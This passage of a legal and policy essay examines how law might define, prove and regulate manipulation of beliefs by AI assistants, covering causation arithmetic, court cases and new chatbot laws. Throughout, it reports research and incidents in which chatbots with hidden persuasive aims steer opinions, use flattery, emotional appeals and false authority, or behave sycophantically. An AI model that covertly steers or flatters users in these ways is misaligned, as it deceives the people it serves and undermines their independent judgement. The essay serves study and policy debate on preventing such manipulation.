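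Greek law on religious conversion is the closest European example of punishing attempts to change a belief. It forbids intruding on another person's religious beliefs by means such as fraud or exploiting that person's inexperience, need or naivety. Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, was convicted after he visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor to discuss religion. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that earlier Greek decisions had made the law clear enough. But it found that his conviction violated religious freedom, because the Greek courts had repeated the words of the statute without showing what improper means he had used.

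Five years later, in *Larissis v. Greece*, the court upheld air force officers' convictions for pressing their faith on men under their command, who may find it hard to walk away from a superior, but not their convictions for preaching to civilians. A European state can therefore punish some attempts to change beliefs even when nobody loses money or falls ill, but it has to identify the improper means. Users can close an AI assistant more easily than an airman can leave his officer, so a state would need something other than rank to make the conduct of the company behind it improper, and secrecy is the obvious candidate.

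### Three definitions for AI

A ban on manipulation by AI would have to regulate only the method of influence, regardless of which side benefits, and permit open campaigning, however effective. Philosophers and lawyers have given accounts of manipulation that yield three possible definitions.

- Covert aim: a person knowingly sets an AI system to favour one side of a public question and hides this from its users.
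- Exploited vulnerability: a person knowingly uses an AI system to change someone's beliefs by exploiting a weakness in her emotions, her circumstances or her way of thinking.
- Intention-agnostic effect: an AI system changes a user's beliefs by subtle means of which she is not fully aware, whether or not anyone intended it.

The table applies them to three systems: the secretly instructed assistant in the referendum case, an honest campaign chatbot that announces it works for the "yes" side and argues only for it, and an assistant that flatters its users by agreeing with whatever they already think.

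| Definition | Referendum case | Honest campaign chatbot | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert aim | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Exploited vulnerability | Covered only if it plays on weaknesses | Covered if it plays on weaknesses | Doubtful |
| Intention-agnostic effect | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |

A definition based on vulnerability covers manipulation that one based on secrecy misses. The legal scholar Helen Norton, whom Cheong discusses, points out that a manipulator can exploit weaknesses without making false claims. It seems wrong for a chatbot to detect a widow's grief and use it to win her vote, even if it has said whom it works for. But a campaigner on crime most needs to reach voters who are worried about burglary, and it is unclear when answering that worry becomes exploiting it. Flattery raises a similar problem, since almost everyone enjoys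 approval. A drafter could limit the definition to a fixed list of vulnerable groups, as the EU's AI Act does, but companies could then steer everyone else. The Greek law refers to need and naivety, which shows how much a definition based on vulnerability would leave to judges.

The intention-agnostic definition follows Cheong, whose reason for leaving out intent is that bias can come from training data, design or use without any one person causing it. She identifies six features of AI manipulation:

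- The user's beliefs, behaviour or decisions change.
- The change comes mainly from interaction with an AI system.
- The user lacks full awareness of the influence or has not given informed consent to it.
- The means are subtle, such as appeals to emotion or adaptation to her habits.
- The effect may build up over time.
- The system can influence many people at once.

These features describe the flattering assistant well, but as an offence they would cover too much. The honest campaign chatbot announces its purpose, but few voters would be fully aware of how it chose its words. A tutor that gradually corrected a pupil's mistakes would probably qualify too, and so might the chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Most users of an assistant are to some degree in the state this definition describes, whereas no court ever found the state described in Article 603. Cheong does not propose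 her definition as a crime. She considers eliminating AI manipulation entirely unrealistic and recommends continuing human oversight.

Covert aim is the only definition that clearly separates the referendum case from the honest chatbot, and it depends on conduct the company can control. It would also satisfy most of the Italian court's concerns, because a judge could read the instruction without measuring anyone's free will. The flattering assistant would fall outside this definition, so the law would have to address it another way, such as through safety duties on developers.

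The definition covers any deliberate setting because a company could bias its assistant without an instruction, by training it on one-sided conversations. But "public question" is still too vague, since almost anything can become political. A company that quietly tells its assistant to correct false claims about vaccines has taken a side on a public question and hidden the fact, but few people would want to prosecute it. Limiting the law to questions on the ballot would remove that case and most of the vagueness, but it would also let a company steer opinion until a referendum was called.

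Disclosure would be a defence, so the law would also have to specify what counts as telling users. A notice at the start of each relevant conversation would be clearer than a general duty to be transparent, and the experiment by Orchinik and Rand suggests that even a short notice would weaken the assistant's influence. An American court might object that the law singles out political speech. Extending it to hidden instructions on every subject would answer that objection, but the law would then also cover a bank that tells its assistant not to recommend rival banks.

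Under this definition, a prosecutor would not have to show that any voter had changed sides, but a voter seeking compensation would still have to prove that the assistant had changed her beliefs.

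## Proving that a system changed someone's mind

A voter who sued the company in the referendum case could probably prove what the assistant told her and that the company had instructed it to favour "yes". She would find it much harder to prove that the instruction changed her mind. On the figures in that case, the chance that any one "yes" supporter holds her view because of the instruction may be only about 11%, and a civil claimant normally has to show a chance of more than 50%.

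### Exposure and technique

Exposure is the easiest part to prove. The voter's conversations are usually still in her account, and she can save them. European data protection law also entitles her to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, without going to court. In the United States she would normally have to sue first and then use discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. English courts call this disclosure and can sometimes order it before a claim begins.

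To show that the assistant steered its users in general, she would also need other people's conversations. Courts have already ordered OpenAI to hand over such records in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. In November 2025 a magistrate judge told the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of them had anything to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

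Ana, whose social media feed filled with attacks on the mayor, would have more trouble proving that it changed her mind. Only the platform has a full record of which posts it showed her and which it ranked too low for her to see.

The technique is harder to prove than exposure because the company holds the instruction and users never see it. Suppose a newspaper asks the assistant 200 times for the main facts about the housing proposal, and 150 of the answers lean towards "yes". Chance cannot explain that, but the facts might really favour the proposal. If the company licensed its model from a developer, the newspaper could ask the model the same question without the company's instruction. A large difference between the two sets of answers would be good evidence that the company had added something.

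Users have noticed a political instruction in a chatbot before, without access to the system. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts. Users noticed the change because the claims were so out of place. They would be unlikely to notice an assistant that slanted its answers about housing only when asked about housing, and a published prompt would not reveal a bias that came from training.

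If the law required proof that messages were manipulative, rather than proof of a hidden instruction, even complete conversations might not be enough. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues, such as false urgency. On clear examples, it matched experts' labels about 95% of the time. On a set made up largely of borderline messages, it matched ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of the borderline messages agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance, and with the ordinary raters no more often than chance. Jurors would also be ordinary raters, so they might disagree with experts about such messages too.

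### The probability of causation

Of the million voters, 450,000 support the proposal, compared with the 400,000 who would have supported it without the instruction. At least 50,000 people therefore support it because of the instruction, but nobody can tell which ones. If a court picked one of the 450,000 supporters at random, the chance that this person supports the proposal because of the instruction would be at least 50,000 ÷ 450,000, or about 11%.

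This is the probability of causation, the chance that a person who was exposed and now holds a view would not have held it without the exposure. If p1 is the share of exposed people who hold the view, and p0 is the share who would have held it anyway, then:

probability of causation ≥ (p1 − p0) ÷ p1

In the referendum case, that gives (0.45 − 0.40) ÷ 0.45 = 0.11.

The formula gives a minimum because a net gain can include people who moved the other way. Suppose the assistant's enthusiasm put off 30,000 people who would otherwise have supported the proposal. It must then have won over 80,000 others to produce a net gain of 50,000, and the probability rises to 80,000 ÷ 450,000, or 18%. The formula is exact only if the instruction turned nobody against the proposal. Without that assumption, the two percentages would fit even the absurd possibility that all 400,000 original supporters changed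 their minds and 450,000 former opponents replaced them, which would make the probability 100%.

The civil standard is "more likely than not", so (p1 − p0) ÷ p1 has to exceed one half, which means p1 must be more than twice p0. Since 40% of users would have supported the proposal anyway, the voter has to show that the company's instruction pushed support above 80%, unless she can show movement in both directions or has evidence about herself.

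The result depends heavily on how common the view already was. If the same five-point gain had raised support from 4% to 9%, the probability would be 5 ÷ 9, or 56%, and the voter could win. This rule makes it easier to sue over an assistant that spreads a fringe belief than over one that tips a close vote, although the second may matter more to the city.

Evidence about the voter herself can change the calculation. Suppose she told the assistant, before the company gave its instruction, that she would vote "no". Suppose also that 5% of users who said this would have switched to "yes" without the instruction, and that 15% switched after it. For someone in that group who switched, the probability that the instruction caused the change is at least 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The company could reply that she also went to a public meeting about the proposal, and that people who went switched more often whether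 or not they used the assistant. Each side would choose the group that suited it, and the court has no formula for deciding which group is right.

### The same sum with real experiments

In the larger of Hackenburg and colleagues' two petition experiments, conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The probability of causation also depends on the share who signed in the control group, so this rise is not necessarily stronger proof than a rise of five points.

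| If this share would sign anyway | Share who sign after persuasion | Probability of causation, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.7% | 66% |
| 19.7% | 39.4% | 50% |
| 30% | 49.7% | 40% |
| 40% | 59.7% | 33% |

On these figures, a signer could meet the civil standard only if fewer than 19.7% of people would have signed without persuasion. In the first experiment, where the rise was 12.8 points, the limit would be 12.8%. So the average signer for a popular cause probably could not prove that the chatbot was responsible, even though these are among the largest measured effects of AI on behaviour.

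Akbulut and colleagues published all the counts needed for the calculation. The table compares people who read one-sided cards with people who talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.

| Outcome | After cards | After chatbot | Probability of causation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to sign a petition | 409 of 1,218 (34%) | 462 of 1,192 (39%) | 13% |
| Changed sides on a policy | 174 of 553 (31%) | 232 of 508 (46%) | 31% |
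| Changed sides between two investment funds | 153 of 435 (35%) | 314 of 504 (62%) | 44% |
| Moved much further towards the fund they already preferred | 99 of 588 (17%) | 269 of 645 (42%) | 60% |
| Moved much further towards the food supplement they already preferred | 315 of 546 (58%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 0% |

Only one outcome exceeds 50%, and it concerns money, where consumer and financial law already offer remedies. The chatbot may have influenced some people in the last row despite the zero, but the group figures are not enough to prove it.

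These percentages are probably too low for a claimant, because the cards were one-sided too. A court would ask what the person would have thought if the company had behaved properly, for instance by giving a balanced answer. The parties would probably argue at length about what counts as balanced.

Researchers also often report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The chatbot raised the share of people who switched between the two funds from 35% to 62%, which is less than double, so the probability of causation is 44%. The odds ratio for the same result was 3.05, and a lawyer who took this to mean that the number of switchers had tripled would put the probability at 67%.

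### Why the voter's own account is weak evidence

The voter could testify that the assistant changed her mind, but psychologists have doubted this kind of evidence since at least 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

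People are not much better at noticing a chatbot's influence. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective view. Those who discussed policy with the chatbot that had a hidden goal rated it 3.7 on average, above the midpoint. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. When the model argued for the theory, participants rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than when it argued against it.

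Asking people how much they learned is a little more useful, but only for opinions. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first petition experiment, versions that people said taught them more also tended to change their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation with signing the petition was −0.15, too weak to distinguish from zero. People's accounts of what they learned would therefore not help a court decide why somebody signed.

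Another problem with the voter's testimony is that, by the time of a trial, she has read about the secret instruction, talked to a lawyer and perhaps turned against the proposal. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, and some of them saw live warnings that named its tactics. Those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim, and rated its advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical. In an earlier trial of the warnings, one person said she had felt pushed, "but I didn't know how", until a label named the tactic.

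Learning about manipulation thus changes how people judge the advice they received. The voter would probably have called the assistant helpful before the newspapers reported the instruction, but afterwards she may sincerely remember pressure she did not feel at the time.

Messages she wrote before anyone suspected the company are better evidence. If she wrote to a friend in March that she opposed the proposal and then put a "yes" poster in her window in June, that would show she changed her mind, but not why, because she also read newspapers and talked to her neighbours in those months.

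### Expert evidence on mental control

If the voter cannot reliably explain why she changed her mind, an expert might offer an explanation. American courts faced such experts in the 1980s, when former members of new religious movements claimed that the groups had brainwashed them.

In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), David Molko and Tracy Leal sued the Unification Church, whose recruiters had drawn them in while denying any connection with it. Both learned the truth before they formally joined, so the church could argue that the lie had not caused them to join. Margaret Singer, a psychologist, and Samuel Benson, a psychiatrist, examined them and concluded that by the time they learned the truth, the church's methods had left them unable to decide freely. The trial judge disregarded this evidence and dismissed the case. California's supreme court revived the fraud claims, reasoning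 that a disagreement among experts about mental control should go to trial.

Two years later a federal court in the same state kept Singer's evidence out. Steven Fishman had filed false claims for money from shareholder lawsuit settlements, and pleaded insanity, arguing that the Church of Scientology had controlled his mind. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), the judge applied a rule that scientific evidence must rest on principles that specialists generally accept. He found that specialists did not generally accept the theory that a group can overcome someone's will without force or threats. The American Psychological Association had declined to endorse a report on the subject by a task force that Singer led, because the report lacked scientific rigour.

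The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same disagreement among experts, but the evidence also served different purposes in the two cases. Molko and Leal could prove the lie about the church without an expert, and needed Singer only to connect it to their decision to join. Fishman's defence rested entirely on the theory of mental control. Someone suing an AI company would do better to start from a concealed fact, such as the secret instruction, as Molko and Leal did.

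The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* replaced the general acceptance rule in federal courts. Judges still consider general acceptance, but they also ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, how often it goes wrong and whether other scientists have reviewed it. Experiments on AI persuasion should do well on this test, because they assign people at random and measure the result. But they yield only averages, so a judge could exclude expert testimony that relies on them to claim that a particular voter would otherwise have voted "no".

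Reading the voter's conversations closely would not supply the missing proof either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people sought everyday advice from an AI model, which in some versions had a hidden aim. They rated their agreement with a related statement before and after. The researchers ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive quality on the conversations, but the scores did not match how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that tried to predict the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in belief change between people, and some models consistently guessed too high or too low. An expert who claimed to identify causation from a transcript would have little evidence that the method works.

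### Effects that courts can prove only in groups

Courts have met the same problem with drugs and pollution, since a tumour usually looks the same whatever caused it. In *Daubert*, which returned to the federal appeal court in California in 1995, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Such defects also occur in children whose mothers never took the drug, so the court held that the families had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. This test applies the formula for the probability of causation to a disease. Other American courts treat doubling as a guide and let a doctor combine a smaller increase with facts about the patient, such as the absence of other risks. That helps when the other risks are few and known, but a voter's opinion on housing has many possible sources.

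Even a probability above 50% may not be enough to prove a claim if it comes only from statistics. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts woman said that a bus had forced her off the road. Only one company had a licence to run a bus route on that street. The state's highest court still rejected her claim, because nothing beyond the odds showed that the bus was the company's.

English law has once allowed a claim in which the probability of causation was not much higher than the voter's 11%. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an office worker at a factory had breathed small amounts of asbestos there and later died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The factory had raised her risk by 18%, so the probability that it caused her cancer was about 15%. The UK Supreme Court upheld her daughter's claim. For this disease, English courts require proof only that an employer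 materially increased the risk, because scientists cannot trace the cancer to a particular exposure and every victim would otherwise lose. Voters face the same difficulty of proof, but the judges made the exception for a fatal disease and have been reluctant to extend it.

Investors have a different shortcut for proving reliance. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court accepted that a share price in an efficient market reflects what a company tells the public, so courts may presume that anyone who bought at the market price relied on the company's false statements, even without reading them. The presumption is fair because everyone pays the same distorted price, and economists can check whether the price moved. The nearest equivalent in a referendum is an opinion poll, but a five-point shift in a poll shows only that some voters changed their minds.

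Some courts avoid the 50% threshold by treating a lost chance as a loss in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Massachusetts' highest court let a patient's family claim for the reduction in his chance of survival after a doctor failed to diagnose his cancer. The family could recover a share of the full damages for his death, in proportion to the chance he lost. English courts have refused to compensate for a lost chance in medical cases.

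Suppose a court valued the loss of an unmanipulated opinion at £900. Each of the 450,000 "yes" supporters would receive one ninth of that, or £100, because the company won over only 50,000 of them. The company would pay £45 million, the same total it would owe if somebody could identify those 50,000 people and give each of them £900. But the 50,000 would get only a ninth of their loss, and the other 400,000 would get money for an opinion they would have held anyway. This method solves the problem of causation only once the lost opinion has a monetary value, and under damage-based law that value is zero.

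### Fault when nobody chose the technique

In the referendum case, a court that obtains the instruction has proof of purpose. Often, though, a company chooses only a goal and the model works out how to reach it. Smith and colleagues review research in which models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. The engineers could truthfully say that they never planned to use flattery. A claimant would then need records of what the company wanted and what it knew.

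- System prompts, with the dates and authors of each change, show what the company wanted. All the persuasive chatbots in the petition experiments had instructions to win a signature without revealing that aim. The same sentence in a commercial prompt would be strong evidence of an intention to conceal.
- Training records show what the company rewarded. A reward model that scores replies by how far they shift opinions is evidence of a plan to persuade, while one that scores them by users' ratings suggests only a wish to please.
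- Internal tests and staff messages show what the company knew before release. OpenAI's testers, for example, had noticed something wrong with the sycophantic 2025 update to ChatGPT.
- Complaints and monitoring logs show what it learned afterwards, and how long it took to act.

Knowledge can be hard to attribute to a company even with all these records. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, which is usually enough for negligence. For crimes that require intention, English judges have traditionally looked for a senior person who had that intention. There may be no such person if a safety team saw the warning signs, a different team set the training goal, and a manager approved the release after reading a summary.

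Negligence also depends on whether the company could reasonably have prevented the harm. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and that one advanced model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A company whose assistant spread such theories could therefore hardly argue that it had no way to prevent this. But the same instruction would do much less to stop an assistant from steering people with true statements.

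Companies resist handing over prompts and training records because these are trade secrets. Courts usually let only the other side's lawyers and experts see them. Tests that a company's lawyers commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit may stay confidential altogether. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses an order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. A court may also presume causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of property or data, so the voter could not use it.

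If disclosure can turn every internal test into evidence, a cautious company may run fewer tests. For a similar reason, American federal courts generally do not allow a claimant to use a later safety improvement as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise leave dangers in place. No equivalent rule protects tests that a company ran before the harm, and such a rule would hide the best evidence of what the company knew.

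### Audits and company experiments

The company is best placed to measure its own effect. It could apply the instruction to a random half of its users and poll both halves. The results would supply both p0 and p1, and the decision to run the test would be evidence of purpose. If it polled 1,000 people in each half, a five-point difference would have a margin of error of about four points, so the probability of causation would lie between about 2% and 20%. Polling ten times as many people would narrow that range considerably.

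If the company gave the instruction to everyone, it left no comparison group. Outsiders may instead compare users with people who never opened the assistant, but this can be badly misleading. In the version of the case with 500,000 other voters, 64% of those who did not use the assistant supported the proposal, compared with 45% of those who did. The two groups differed before the instruction existed, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the assistant had turned people against the proposal.

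A court-appointed expert could instead run a new experiment, recruiting volunteers and assigning them at random to the assistant with or without the instruction. The expert would need the model the company used at the time. Companies retire models quickly, and by the time Bowen Wan's parents sued, OpenAI had discontinued the one she used, so a claimant would have to ask early for an order to preserve the model. Even with that model, the experiment could not reproduce everyday use.

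A Facebook slide about Instagram, leaked in 2021, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues and that it was based on their own accounts. The slide was good evidence that the company knew of a possible problem, but the girls' accounts were weak evidence of how much of it Instagram had caused.

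Audits that count the manipulative cues in a system's messages are also weak evidence of its effect, since Akbulut and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both found such cues a poor guide to changes in belief. A regulator relying on such an audit might penalise an assistant that frightens its users without persuading them, and clear the assistant in the referendum case, which can influence users just by choosing which true facts to present.

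## Forms a law against epistemic manipulation could take

A law can spare the voter in the referendum case from having to prove that the assistant changed her mind. It could award her a fixed sum, let a regulator ban particular techniques, make companies test their systems and state their aims, hold an assistant to the standards of a professional adviser, or make the worst conduct a crime. Legislators have tried or proposed versions of all five, mostly to protect children and shoppers. The table shows the closest real rules as of early December 2026.

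| Design | Nearest real rule | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue for a fixed sum | California's SB 243, in force | The user | A breach that caused an "injury in fact" | $1,000 per breach, or the actual loss if larger |
| Ban on listed techniques | EU Digital Fairness Act, proposed | An authority, consumers, their organisations or competitors | The trader used the technique | Fine of 6% of turnover |
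| Duty to test and keep records | California's SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | A public prosecutor | The operator neglected a duty | $15,000 per affected child |
| Duty to disclose aims | EU political advertising regulation, in force | A national authority | A political message lacked its label | Fine of 6% of turnover |
| Duty of loyalty | Digital Fairness Act's rule on shopping agents, proposed | As for listed techniques | The agent hid a payment or conflict of interest | Fine of 6% of turnover |
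| Criminal offence | UK offence of foreign interference, in force | A prosecutor | Misleading conduct, linked to a foreign power, that was meant to interfere in politics | 14 years in prison |

### A right to sue for a fixed sum

A law could set fixed damages so that courts don't have to put a price on a changed opinion. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a user of a companion chatbot can claim $1,000 for each breach, plus legal fees. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which may include a general assistant that remembers its users.

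The voter could not use this law. It requires operators to have a plan for users who mention suicide, and to disclose that the chatbot is a machine if people might otherwise be misled. A secret political instruction breaches neither duty. She would also have to show an "injury in fact", the phrase American courts use for the concrete kind of injury at issue in *TransUnion*. California's judges may interpret the phrase more broadly, but a changed opinion would still be a weak example of such an injury.

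Other states have similar laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted twelve in September 2026, three of them already in force (*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). These laws commonly require notices that the user is talking to AI, protection for minors and help in a crisis, and ban AI from posing as a licensed professional. Oregon's law, which starts in January 2027, also offers $1,000 per breach, but only to people whom the breach harmed, according to Mondaq's *Pacific Northwest Leads On AI Companion Regulation*. Washington's law comes closest to naming manipulation as the wrong, because it forbids "manipulative engagement techniques" towards minors, such as excessive praise (Sheppard Mullin, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026). But it is enforced through the state's consumer protection act, under which private claimants must show an injury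 to their business or property.

A legislature could drop the requirement that plaintiffs prove injury. Illinois did this in 2008 for companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without written consent. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a mother sue an amusement park that had taken her teenage son's thumbprint, although she did not allege that anyone had misused it. Liability under such a law can become excessive. In 2023 the court held that every scan was a separate breach, and the restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff scanned their fingers at work, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year the legislature limited each person to one award.

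A law could let each of a city's voters claim $1,000 from a company that secretly instructed its assistant to favour one side. If a million people claimed and the instruction had won that side 50,000 supporters, the company would owe $1 billion, or $20,000 per supporter gained. That would deter almost anyone, but most of the money would go to people whose opinions never changed. A cap tied to the company's turnover would make the total less arbitrary. In practice, companies are more likely to pay too little, because users have no reason to sue over an instruction they don't know about. American companies can also use their terms of service to make customers bring claims one at a time before a private arbitrator, which few people would do for $1,000.

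### A ban on listed techniques

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts 52 practices that the Act would treat as unfair in all cases, ten of them dark patterns. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, these include false claims that a product is scarce or popular, and repeatedly asking customers to reconsider when they try to cancel. An authority would not have to show that any of these practices was likely to distort a decision.

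The ban on false claims of popularity is a commercial version of a rule against manufactured consent, meaning a false appearance of agreement. But like the directive, the Act protects only "transactional" decisions, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so it still does not cover votes or invented supporters of a housing proposal. Concealing a commercial purpose can be a misleading omission, but the concealed purpose in the referendum case is political.

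Lists are clear but easy to design around, so the proposal also forbids unlisted designs that deceive or manipulate consumers into decisions they would not otherwise take. The trade association techUK, in *The Digital Fairness Act*, calls this definition "somewhat vague" and notes that the Commission could itself add to the list as practices change. Such a power would be dangerous in a law about political persuasion, because the officials in office could ban their opponents' most effective techniques. In the EU, Parliament or the member states can veto such additions, but this safeguard works only when a majority of either disagrees with the Commission.

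Before the proposal appeared, Apple, Google and TikTok argued that existing law already covers these harms (Goutbeek 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*). But under the existing directive, authorities have to assess most practices case by case, which is slow. Some members of the European Parliament think the proposal does too little, especially about addictive features such as autoplay and simulated relationships. For adults, companies would only have to provide a way to switch these off. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called this a "historic mistake" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*). Her objection is strong when a feature influences people without their noticing, since they have no reason to look for the switch.

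To cover the referendum case, a legislature would have to list the hidden instruction itself as a forbidden technique and apply the ban outside commerce. A regulator would then have to prove only that the instruction existed and that the company hid it. A ban on one-sided answers would also catch honest mistakes, and officials would have to decide which facts a balanced answer needs.

### Duties to test and keep records

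A regulator must find a hidden instruction before it can prove it. Besliu (2025), in *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, points out that evidence of purpose under the AI Act lies in company files, and such material has so far come out only through leaks. Provider duties make the company create the evidence before anyone complains.

California's strongest example is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, under which a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must:

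- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and record how it did so
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from using disproportionate flattery, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging emotional reliance
- pay for an independent audit every two years, with the first due by January 2029 for chatbots already available.

A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent breach and $15,000 for an intentional one, without having to show that flattery changed what a child believed. A company that negligently let its chatbot flatter 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. Children and parents can also sue, but only for actual harm, meaning a financial loss over $1,000 or serious emotional distress. Dividing enforcement this way limits excessive claims much better than Illinois's law did.

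Of all these rules, SB 1119 comes closest to addressing sycophantic assistants, though only for children. But its risk assessment covers only physical, financial, psychological and discriminatory harms and intrusions on privacy, so it leaves out effects on opinions. A company could find that its chatbot had given thousands of teenagers a false view of a public question and have no duty under this law to act.

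The EU's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, goes a little further. Zarkos (2026) explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that companies would have to test chatbots for risks to children's fundamental rights, development and well-being before release, and monitor them afterwards. They would also have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It is unclear how anyone would test for that. Zarkos describes an experiment with 284 pairs of parents and adolescents, in which the adolescents trusted a chatbot more and felt closer to it when it wrote in a more personal style. This shows an immediate reaction, not a dependency. Roeingh (2026) doubts in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that a provider can easily test for harm that emerges only over time. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover,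 according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts completed in July 2025, explicitly covers beliefs. It lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, and describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, on a large scale or among important decision-makers. Signatories must measure how far a model could be used in this way, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused.

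The code would probably not stop the company in the referendum case. Its duties fall on the developer of a model, not on a customer who adds a secret instruction. They also depend largely on the computing power used in training, but the *Levers* experiments made a small model that runs on a laptop about as persuasive as a far larger one. Cheong argues in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* that manipulation can enter at every stage of making an AI system, so a useful duty to keep records would cover training goals and test results as well as system prompts.

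Cost is the main objection. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 1119, the state's chamber of commerce complained that the bill was too prescriptive, and a group representing startups said startups would bear disproportionate costs. Legislators responded by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. That exemption is reasonable for small firms with few users, but a company below the threshold can still run an assistant that a million people use. Audits may also find little, since each company pays its own auditor and the full reports stay confidential.

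NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes technology companies helping to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. But company support does not prove that a law is weak. OpenAI publicly backed SB 1119, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), even though the bill contains most of the duties described above.

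Governments can misuse provider duties too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The conduct this bans is very close to the definition of a covert aim, and the order lets companies comply partly by disclosing their system prompts. But its main example of an ideology was diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the president's opponents. A regulator that had to publish its reasons and test the same question from both sides would be harder to misuse this way.

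### Whether disclosure works

Disclosure is cheaper than testing and restricts speech less than a ban. A disclosure law can require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, or to tell them what the machine is for. Most current rules require only the first. Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious. In Utah, a business generally has to disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a customer clearly asks, according to Mondaq's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency To Risk Management*. These rules would not help in the referendum case, because every user already knows that the assistant is a machine.

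Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does little to reduce its effect on them. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the message changed people's opinions. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result for sycophantic advice.

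Telling people about a purpose works better. Orchinik and Rand tested a notice saying that a model may have instructions to persuade, and it cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%. If a notice worked equally well in the referendum case, the company would gain 2.6 points instead of 5, or 26,000 supporters instead of 50,000. In the version with 500,000 other voters, the proposal would then fail by 754,000 votes to 746,000 instead of passing. This estimate is optimistic because participants read the notice once, just before a single conversation, and people who see it every day may stop reading it.

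A company that wants to persuade people has good reason to hide that aim. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people thought political outreach less acceptable and a greater threat to their freedom when it was meant to persuade rather than inform them, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Voluntary notices would therefore mostly come from companies with nothing to hide. Compulsory labels can also fail without checks. Şimşek cites an analysis of 354 TikTok accounts that posted mostly AI-generated material, in which only 10% of the creators labelled this material consistently and 55% of it had no label.

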